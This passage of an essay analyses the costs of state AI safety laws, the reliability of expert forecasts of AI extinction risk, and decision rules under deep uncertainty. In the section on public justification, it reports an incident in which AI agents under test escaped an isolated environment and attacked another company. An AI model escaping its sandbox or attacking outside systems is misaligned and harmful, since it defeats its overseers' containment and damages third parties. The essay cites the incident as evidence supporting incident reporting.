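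The existing state laws contain no waiting period. A Californian developer publishes its report before or at the same time as a release and doesn't need anyone's approval. New York bars a large developer from operating there until it has registered and paid its share, but the developer can do both long before a model is ready. The Illinois audit is annual and checks a company's compliance, so it need not delay any particular release. Delays could still happen if a company's lawyers hold a model back until every document is perfect, or if an audit takes engineers away from their work. Researchers could look for delays by comparing release schedules before and after January 2026, but it would be difficult to separate the law's effect from other changes in the industry that year.

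The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that governments should act on AI risks they cannot measure, but he grants that regulation could be unjustified if the innovation it prevents is worth more than the harm it averts. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more, but he gives no figure for the lost innovation.

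### Small firms, open models and incumbents

Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of revenue at small companies. A $5 million compliance team costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. If these costs keep new companies out of the market, established developers face less competition and customers pay higher prices, effects that a compliance budget doesn't include.

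The American laws deal with the problem through their thresholds. A start-up that trains smaller models has no duties under them. One that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish basic facts about its model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report incidents. California's lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passing the bill. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

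A duty that assumes continuing control over a model would be especially hard for open-weight developers to meet, because they publish the trained model itself and cannot monitor or recall the copies that others download and alter. The state laws mostly avoid this problem. The security measures that a framework must describe concern unreleased models, and neither law forbids publishing a model. A small company that adapts somebody else's open model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 calculations of its own. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an earlier version of New York's act also covered smaller models into which a developer had transferred a frontier model's abilities, if that work cost at least $5 million. The final act dropped this clause.

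Support for and opposition to SB 53 are weak evidence of whether it entrenches incumbents. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, backed the bill, which a critic could read as an incumbent welcoming a barrier to its rivals. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, trade groups whose members include some of the largest technology companies, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, which suggests they did not see it as a gift to big companies. The thresholds are better evidence, and they suggest that the state laws do little to entrench incumbents. The EU's rules deserve more suspicion because their basic duties have no revenue threshold, although the AI Act exempts open models from some of the documentation unless they pose a systemic risk.

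### Do light rules grow?

A cheap law may be the first step towards an expensive one. The recent record shows movement in both directions.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required shutdown mechanisms, outside audits and safety protocols before training, and created a new state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The legislature later removed the audits from its successor, SB 53, and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The first version of New York's bill also required an annual independent audit, but the final version does not.

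Audit requirements soon returned when Illinois enacted them in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that regulators may now move from asking companies to describe their safety work to having outsiders check it. In November, before the first RAISE Act had taken effect, Fox-Sowell's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposal for state-licensed audits and possible limits on the computing power that AI companies use. New York's Attorney General set up a unit that month to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

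The regulatory burden can grow in some ways without a new law. New York's office can consider further reporting duties under its existing powers. The computing threshold is a fixed number, so more companies will meet it as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators raise it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

The worry about growth is therefore reasonable, but the cost-benefit calculation should include only the growth that the first law causes. Illinois required audits without first passing a lighter law, though its legislators copied much of the text from states that had passed one. A first law might also reduce the pressure for more regulation by letting politicians show that they have already acted. Suppose a reporting law makes a later, badly designed law 10 percentage points more likely, and the later law would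 cost $5 billion more than it is worth. This adds an expected cost of $500 million, which could easily exceed all the reporting law's other costs combined. If the later law would be worth more than it costs, the same calculation gives an expected benefit. Two years of history in three states is too little evidence to estimate the change in probability, so an honest analyst would try several values and see whether the conclusion changes.

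### Foreign rivals and false reassurance

Another objection is that domestic rules help foreign competitors. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose income and military advantage, and the most capable systems might come from companies that take less care.

The effect of these rules on the AI race depends mostly on how long they delay developers, since a few million dollars of paperwork will not decide it. If a finished model waits a week for its documents, work on the next one can continue, so the company may lose only a week of its lead. Some foreign developers are also subject to the rules, because New York's act covers models that operate in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters. The act doesn't apply to a foreign company that stays out of the American market, or to a foreign government's own laboratory.

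Jackson (2026), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, offers a more ambitious reply in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He argues that countries compete for the benefits of AI minus the damage from accidents and misuse, so a country that reaches advanced AI second but handles its risks better could gain more over time. His argument relies on hypothetical scenarios in which AI accidents are common, and it focuses mostly on how society uses AI and recovers when it fails, so it gives only limited support to rules on developers. It does show that critics would have to estimate the harm from losing the lead, and weigh it against the accidents avoided, before the objection could justify rejecting a low-cost rule.

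False reassurance could do harm without adding to compliance costs. A hospital might see that a developer has published a safety framework and skip its own checks, or legislators might consider the problem solved. The expert group whose report led to SB 53 warned, in a passage the bill's sponsors quoted to legislators, that people may take the results of safety tests as assurances of safety. SB 53 sets no standard for what a framework must achieve, so a developer can comply with a weak one, and would pass an audit that only checks whether it followed its own framework. However, California and New York both forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and people can at least criticize a weak framework once it is public. The evidence for false reassurance is a warning from experts, and nobody has measured how often it happens. The estimate of the law's effect on risk should still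 include it, because it could in principle turn a small benefit into a loss.

### Pauses and limits on open release

The costs are much higher when a policy stops an activity. In the invented example, a halt that delayed the new products by a year would cost $100 billion. A real halt could cost far more, because it would also delay the products due to follow.

A ban on publishing open models would impose costs every year it stayed in force. Researchers could no longer examine the inner workings of the newest models, and companies could not adapt them freely or run them on their own machines. If those uses were worth $10 billion a year, ten years of the ban would cost $100 billion, as much as the one-year halt.

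The table compares these sums with the Californian figure, again on the cautious inputs.

| What the cost includes | Cost | Risk reduction needed | Efficacy needed if the risk is 1% | Efficacy needed if the risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's own spending over ten years | $22 million | 1 in 30 million | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
| The invented rule, paperwork only | $50 million | 1 in 13 million | 0.0008% | 0.08% |
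| The invented rule with a week's delay | $2 billion | 1 in 330,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| A one-year halt, or a ten-year ban on open models | $100 billion | 1 in 6,500 | 1.5% | impossible |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 can consistently support a reporting law and oppose a halt. Eliminating the entire risk would be worth about $65 billion, which is less than the halt costs. A paperwork rule that delays products by a week is a harder case, because she would have to believe it removes 3% of the risk. If the risk is 1%, even the halt needs to remove only 1.5% of it to justify its cost. But a halt that only postponed the catastrophe by a year would remove much less of the risk than it seemed to, and would still delay the products by a year.

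## Can policy rest on existing estimates of the risk?

The case for a costly policy such as a halt depends on how large the risk from AI is. Researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate it, and the estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Some critics think governments should ignore them.

### The main estimates

The most elaborate attempt to estimate the risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and good records in forecasting, spent months making predictions and trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that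 the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, while another quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

The research project AI Impacts asks a broader question of a larger group. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals how likely it is that future progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), and 1,321 of them answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and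 After a Public Event* (2026), which is also the source for the number who answered.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

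The question has no deadline, so a researcher who expects a disaster in three centuries can give the same answer as one who expects it by 2030. It also covers disempowerment, which would not necessarily kill anyone. The 10% therefore cannot be used directly to calculate deaths prevented over a decade.

About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, down from 15% in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and those who replied may differ from the rest. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation because he thought many of the questions took the existential threat for granted. If others refused for the same reason, the published figures are too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method partly by saying that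 differently worded versions of the question produced similar answers. That addresses the wording, but not how the people who didn't reply would have answered. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from May and June 2026. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked a standing panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The medians were:

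| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are conditional, so an official who wants one overall figure also needs the probability of each kind of progress. The panel agreed much more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

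Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These researchers know the technology well, but they are self-selected. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its subjects through its own contacts and acknowledges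 that they are not representative.

None of these figures, except perhaps Williams's, is quite the baseline risk that a cost-benefit analysis needs. Most forecasters estimate the risk in the world they expect, including whatever governments do in it. Some of the Institute's panel, for example, expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who says 1% because she expects strict regulation should give a higher figure for a world without it. The correction is probably small for one low-cost law among many, but it could be large for a sweeping policy that forecasters already expect.

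### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that nobody can currently justify a probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic, and that governments should therefore not base policy on one. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to probabilities for one-off events in principle.

An insurer justifies a probability by counting accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. AI has never caused anything like extinction, so forecasters have used other reference classes, such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or to lose control of it.

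There are far fewer records of AI disasters than of terrorist attacks, and even a long record may not help us estimate the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, finds the trend linking the number of deaths to how often such attacks occur, and extends it to the whole human race. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in fifty years. But the trend fits attacks over a thousandfold range of deaths, and extinction would mean ten million times as many deaths as the top of that range. If the trend line bends down very slightly, the estimate falls by a factor of a thousand or more.

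A good theory can make up for a lack of past catastrophes to study. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. They can also calculate how big an asteroid would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't show whether people could control the system.

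Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the problem is more basic, because analysts cannot list the ways advanced AI might do great harm and so do not know which events to assign probabilities to. They suggest having one team write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The American government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 it had them calculate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, this method would improve on a survey by giving reasons for each number, but the underwriters would still have to judge the probabilities without a record of past cases.

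### Two forecasters

A good record on other questions is not enough to support a forecaster's estimate when the forecaster has no data or theory. To show why, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so if the true probability is 1 in a million, G's estimate is ten thousand times too high.

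Forecasting competitions use scoring rules to expose errors. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, so a confident mistake lowers it sharply. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

F and G give identical forecasts for 99% of events. In the other 1%, the event usually doesn't happen, and G's excess caution then lowers its score by at most about 0.01 points under the logarithmic rule. Averaged over all events, F's lead is no more than about a ten-thousandth of a point, while luck changes a single score by several tenths. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. Under the Brier rule, it would need about a trillion.

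Those figures assume that F and G forecast different events. Most of the noise is chance in how the events turn out, and when the events differ, F may be unlucky where G is not. If they forecast the same events, the same luck affects both and largely cancels out, so roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and an insurer could collect that many.

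Nobody can test how well forecasters predict AI catastrophes, because there are no similar events to test them on. A better scoring rule would not solve this problem, and skill at predicting rare fires or storms may not carry over to AI.

### Reasons to suspect the numbers are too high

Errors in the estimates may also persist because nobody can detect them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high because people often become AI researchers believing that AI will change the world, and because giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. People worried about extinction may also be more inclined to take up forecasting.

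They add that the logarithmic rule gives forecasters a reason to err on the high side. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, whereas one who gives 1% to something that never happens loses almost nothing. In a note, they concede that the rule rewards a forecaster with a wide range of estimates for reporting the average of that range. This is less of a problem for cost-benefit analysis, because an expected-value calculation requires the average.

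Agreement between forecasters may mean little if they have all seen the same numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave answers clustered around 10% when asked the AI Impacts question. The researchers point out that these are not 241 independent judgements, since the models probably learned the figure from published surveys of experts. Human respondents read the same surveys, so their answers may not be independent either.

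The form of the question can matter even more. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute test in which members of the public, asked for a percentage, gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the Institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. If that were the whole risk, even the $22 million that California expected to spend on SB 53 would be wasted. These respondents had not spent months studying the subject, and experts' answers might depend less on the form of the question. But experts also usually answer in percentages, and nobody knows how much lower their estimates would be in the "1 in X" format.

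### Does the public have to be able to check the reasons?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, even if the forecasts were accurate, a government that limits people's freedom would owe them reasons they can examine. In their view, a liberal democracy should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who bans open AI models because the median expert put the risk at 3% has not given such a reason, because the experts cannot explain where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the explanation matters most when a policy is expensive and some people bear much more of the expense than others.

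This is a good objection to treating a survey median as conclusive. It has less force against a break-even argument, because the public can check the steps. California could publish how much SB 53 would have to reduce the risk to justify the state's spending on it, and point to evidence that developers sometimes lose control of their systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and outside investigators found that roughly 700 agents took part, as SMARTmania reports. The attack is a reason for incident reporting that citizens can look into without trusting anyone's estimate of extinction risk, though it doesn't show that AI could kill billions of people.

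Another problem is that the principle requires only the state to justify itself. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes other people to danger based on its own belief that the risk is small or worth taking, and reasonable people reject that belief too. A rule that binds only the state will favour whoever wants to go ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor would need a further argument for why the people exposed to the risk are owed no similar justification.

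Some low-cost policies, such as research grants and a government testing team, cost taxpayers money but don't restrict anyone. Governments routinely fund research on the basis of contested expert judgement. The legitimacy argument is strongest against bans, weaker against a duty to disclose, and close to irrelevant for grants.

### Can a government do without a number?

Rejecting a policy also requires a view of the risk. A minister who turns down a reporting law because the danger is too speculative has implicitly judged that the law's likely benefit is smaller than its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that either.

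Defenders of forecasting argue for stating such judgements as numbers, because people understand words like "unlikely" in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, citing Lina Khan, who as head of the Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. They think that figure is about a thousand times too high for the label, and conclude that numbers don't help people communicate. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, people wouldn't have known how worried she was.

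People who put a number on the risk also commit themselves to how they will respond to evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happens, she can consistently raise her estimate of the catastrophe to at most 1 in 10,000, which is her original estimate divided by the 1% chance she gave the attack. Someone who began at 10% and gave the attack an 80% chance can go no higher than 12.5%. If either of them goes higher, their original numbers were wrong, and others can point this out.

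Forecasts of one-off events have sometimes been useful. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by February 11, when some commentators were still saying that it would not happen. Russia invaded on February 24. This example gives only limited support to forecasts of extinction, because the forecasters could learn from earlier wars, satellites could photograph the troops, and within weeks everyone knew who had been right.

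### Errors in both directions

An unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver had split the contest into stages, given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied. His mistake was probably to treat the stages as independent. A candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked, and so more likely to survive the next. Forecasters often break an AI catastrophe into steps in the same way, so their estimates could be too low for the same reason.

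Existing estimates may also be too low if they assumed slower AI progress than experts now expect. In 2016, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024 the date was 2042, according to Portfolio. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow. However, the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a date of 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

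Overestimating and underestimating a risk by the same factor don't cancel out. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 0.1%, and the true figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of 1% and 0.01% is about 0.5%, five times the original estimate. Even if there is only a 1 in 11 chance that the risk is ten times higher, and it is otherwise ten times lower, the average is still 0.1%. So showing that a forecast is probably too high doesn't justify using a lower one in a cost-benefit analysis, unless the critic also shows that the chance of it being much too low is small enough.

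### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for this less persuasive, and they set those reasons aside because advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so must defend them.

A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inadequate, but it doesn't justify examining errors in only one direction. A court that presumes a defendant innocent still hears the evidence against him. Judging how large the risk is requires considering both upward and downward biases in the estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor list only the upward ones.

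It is still reasonable to place the burden of proof on a restriction's advocates, because a ban immediately takes something valuable from people, and if the danger turns out to be imaginary, they have lost it for nothing. But if that is the reason, a restriction that takes less should require less proof. To justify its cost, a $100 billion halt must lower the risk by more than 4,000 times as much as California's spending on SB 53 would need to, so an advocate of the halt has to prove a far larger claim.

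Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this in part. For policies with lower stakes, such as preparing for economic disruption, they say it matters less whether the forecasts would satisfy every reasonable person. They don't say how much lower the standard should be, or apply this reasoning to a reporting law for frontier developers.

Advocates of even a cheap policy still have to explain how it would reduce the risk, and a hundred cheap laws would be expensive together. People may also object to compulsion itself, not only to its cost. A small company forced to hand over documents has a complaint even if the paperwork takes an afternoon. That complaint deserves some weight, but surely much less than a researcher's complaint that the state has banned her work.

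### What the estimates can support

The table converts the main estimates into an average risk per decade, assuming the risk is constant, and shows what share of that risk a policy would have to remove to repay its cost.

| Estimate for AI | Stated risk by 2100 | Average per decade | Efficacy needed, $1 billion policy | Efficacy needed, $100 billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, AI experts' upper quartile | 12% | 1.6% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
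| XPT, AI experts' median | 3% | 0.4% | 0.04% | 4% |
| XPT, superforecasters' median | 0.38% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 31% |
| XPT, AI experts' lower quartile | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 48% |
| 2026 panel, experts' median, rapid progress | 10% | 1.4% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2026 panel, experts' median, slow progress | 2% | 0.3% | 0.06% | 6% |

All the rows use the same value for the deaths in a catastrophe, based on five-ninths of Americans dying. This is too low for the XPT rows, because extinction kills everyone. It may be too high for the 2026 panel, whose threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's population, so the efficacy needed in the panel's rows could be up to about five and a half times what the table shows.

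The estimates do not establish even the order of magnitude of the risk. The figures in the table differ by a factor of about fifty, and the table leaves out the lowest quarter of the superforecasters, whose answers were close to zero. The 1% a decade that Shulman and Thornley take from Toby Ord is near the top of the range, so an official who quotes only that figure is taking a side in the dispute.

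The figures describe a range of opinion, and the true risk could lie outside it, especially if asking for percentages pushed everybody's answers upwards. But a much weaker claim may be enough to justify a $1 billion policy. If the policy would remove 1% of whatever risk there is, it repays its cost when the average risk over the decade is at least 1 in 6,500. Someone who gives the XPT's AI experts a 4% chance of being right with their median, and otherwise thinks the risk is zero, reaches that figure. If she trusts only the superforecasters, she has to give their median a 31% chance. To reject the policy because the risk is too small, she therefore has to be fairly confident that the estimates are far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor largely succeed in showing that the estimates are unreliable, but this does not by itself justify that confidence.

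The surveys don't support the 1%, though. Respondents estimated how large the risk is, and none of the figures here shows how much a reporting law or an outside test would reduce it.

The dispute about the numbers matters a great deal for the $100 billion policy. To justify its cost, the policy would have to remove about 1% of the risk if the more worried AI experts are right, and nearly half if the less worried ones are. Nobody has a tested way of telling which group to believe, so a government that imposed a halt based on these surveys would be relying on their least reliable part.

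## How should a government choose when no single probability can be defended?

The surveys give officials a wide range of estimates and no tested way to choose among them. Economists call this deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term for cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. He thinks pure cases are rare. More often, officials face what he calls bounded uncertainty, in which they are sure that a probability lies between, say, 1% and 5% but cannot narrow it further. For AI the bounds are very wide. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has grounds for an answer.

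### Averaging the candidates

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so in their view an official who cannot choose between two estimates can average them, weighting each by her confidence in it. Suppose she is 90% confident that the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is 1 in a million, and 10% confident that it is 1%. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.1%.

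Nearly all of that average comes from the higher estimate. If the sceptics' figure were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, the average would still be 0.1%. But if she cut her confidence in the 1% estimate from 10% to 1%, the average would fall to about 0.01%. Her trust in the more worried experts therefore matters far more than the sceptics' exact figure.

That follows from what she believes, though it may seem unfair to the sceptics, whose estimate she holds with 90% confidence. A geometric average, which gives extreme estimates less influence, would put the risk at about 1 in 400,000, too low to justify spending $1 billion to remove 1% of it. But she cannot adopt that figure and keep her 10% confidence in the higher estimate, because that confidence alone implies a risk of 1 in 1,000.

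The 10% is the weak point, because an official who cannot defend a probability of catastrophe may be no better able to defend a probability that a particular group of experts is right. She could instead weight every estimate equally, a rule known as the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to favour one probability is not a reason to think them equally likely. Equal weights would raise her average to 0.5%, and adding a third estimate would change it again.

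### Does every choice imply a probability?

Phillips-Robins argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea for policymakers. People who insist that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train to work, and would stay home if they thought an attack was likely. He follows the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability.

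A Dutch book argument tries to show that it is irrational to set betting prices that break the laws of probability. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. She pays $1.20 and is certain to get back $1. To avoid such losses, she has to make her prices for the two tickets add up to $1, as the laws of probability require.

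The usual reply is that she can refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that a government cannot, since doing nothing is also a choice.

A government's decision reveals only a limit on the probability it is acting on. A government that adopts a $1 billion policy that it expects to remove 1% of the risk acts as if the risk is at least 1 in 6,500, but it could make the same choice if it believed the risk was 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5.

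Sunstein adds that a probability inferred from a choice may have no basis. An observer could work out the probabilities implied by his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, but nobody would set policy by those probabilities. Phillips-Robins would reply that the remedy for a poor estimate is a better one, and that rules of thumb about precaution are open to the same biases. That remedy works well where better evidence is available. For AI, an official should state the probability her decision implies, but stating it does not make it better supported.

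### The case for a range

Some philosophers think that a person with poor evidence should not have a precise degree of belief. Elga (2010) argues against this view in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, but first illustrates it with two examples. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of thousands of tosses, everyone should be about 83% confident of heads next time. But if a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste, these philosophers would say that you should not have a precise degree of confidence that the next object will be toothpaste.

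When the evidence is unspecific, any exact probability looks absurd. Defenders of imprecise probabilities say the right response is a range, such as 10% to 80%, even for people with the time and ability to calculate an exact figure. James Joyce, one of the philosophers Elga quotes, holds that imprecise beliefs are the proper response to unspecific evidence, and Isaac Levi writes that a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". On this view, an official who says the AI risk is 0.1% claims to know more than she does, even if she reached the figure by averaging.

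Such a person's beliefs consist of a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a precise number to every event. When she learns something, she updates each function separately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains. Suppose her functions put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million, 0.1% and 5%, and she sees a warning sign that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The three figures rise to about 1 in 100,000, 1% and 34%, but the range is still enormous.

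Elga's objection concerns what such a person should do. He imagines two bets on whether it will rain, offered one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, so refusing both is a mistake. A person with a precise probability never refuses both, because she will want Bet A if she puts the chance of rain below 60% and Bet B if she puts it above 40%. But someone whose range runs from 10% to 80% would expect to lose on Bet A at the top of her range and on Bet B at the bottom. Many of the decision rules that philosophers have proposed for imprecise beliefs allow her to turn down both.

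A government that uses different probabilities to judge different policies can pay more than it needs to for the same protection. Suppose it expects a $1 billion research programme and a $10 billion restriction each to remove 1% of the risk. It rejects the programme because the risk might be only 1 in a million, and later adopts the restriction because the risk might be 5%. Some probability in the government's range could justify each decision. But however large the risk is, the opposite pair of decisions would have provided the same protection for $9 billion less.

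Elga considers several solutions and rejects them all. The bettor could use the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she might as well have held that precise probability from the start. She could narrow her range whenever she acts, but then choosing to wear a raincoat would make her more confident of rain without her learning anything about the weather. Or she could plan to accept Bet B if she turns down Bet A. Elga asks why someone who cares only about money should stick to that plan, since Bet B pays the same whether or not she was offered Bet A.

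This last objection is weaker against governments. Companies and citizens rely on a government's plans, so breaking them does harm, and a written policy can require later decisions to fit earlier ones. Elga's conclusion is also about perfectly rational agents, and he notes that some of the rules he criticises may suit people who are less than perfectly rational. Other philosophers reject his conclusion. Levi accepted that a rational person may use different probabilities in the two decisions, and *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) argues that sequences of choices like Elga's are evidence for imprecise beliefs.

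Even if Elga is right that probabilities should be precise, he says the same evidence may permit several different ones, so a government would still have to choose among them. Two officials could put the probability of catastrophe at 1 in a million and 5%, both be rational by his standard, and disagree about almost every AI policy.

### Three policies and three levels of risk

Decision rules for deep uncertainty are meant to work without weights on the candidate probabilities. In the following example, the policies are invented, and a catastrophe would do $646 trillion in damage, the figure that follows from the cautious inputs used earlier. The cheap policy costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk. The strict policy costs $500 billion and removes 20%. The risk over the decade is 1 in a million, 0.1% or 5%, and nobody can say which.

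The middle columns show each policy's expected gain compared with doing nothing.

| Policy | Risk is 1 in a million | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 5% | Largest expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | $32.3 trillion | $5,960 billion |
| Cheap | −$1 billion | +$5.5 billion | +$322 billion | $32.0 trillion | $5,638 billion |
| Strict | −$500 billion | −$371 billion | +$5,960 billion | $26.3 trillion | $500 billion |

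The cheap policy is better than inaction unless the risk is 1 in a million, in which case it wastes about $1 billion. It is the best of the three options if the risk is 0.1%, which is roughly the weighted average of the official's two estimates. The strict policy is best only if the risk is 5%.

### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is one version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act firmly against extreme threats even when nobody knows how probable they are.

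The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense only when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about what she could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and faces alternatives that could turn out so badly that she could hardly accept them. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, gives an example that Sunstein repeats. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, you should choose B.

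Gardiner's option B works because it rules out being shot. A cheap AI policy leaves 99% of the risk in place, so it is more like an option that pays $50 and makes being shot slightly less likely. In other respects the policy seems to suit Rawls's conditions well, because the risk is uncertain, the worst outcome is terrible, and the policy costs each American very little.

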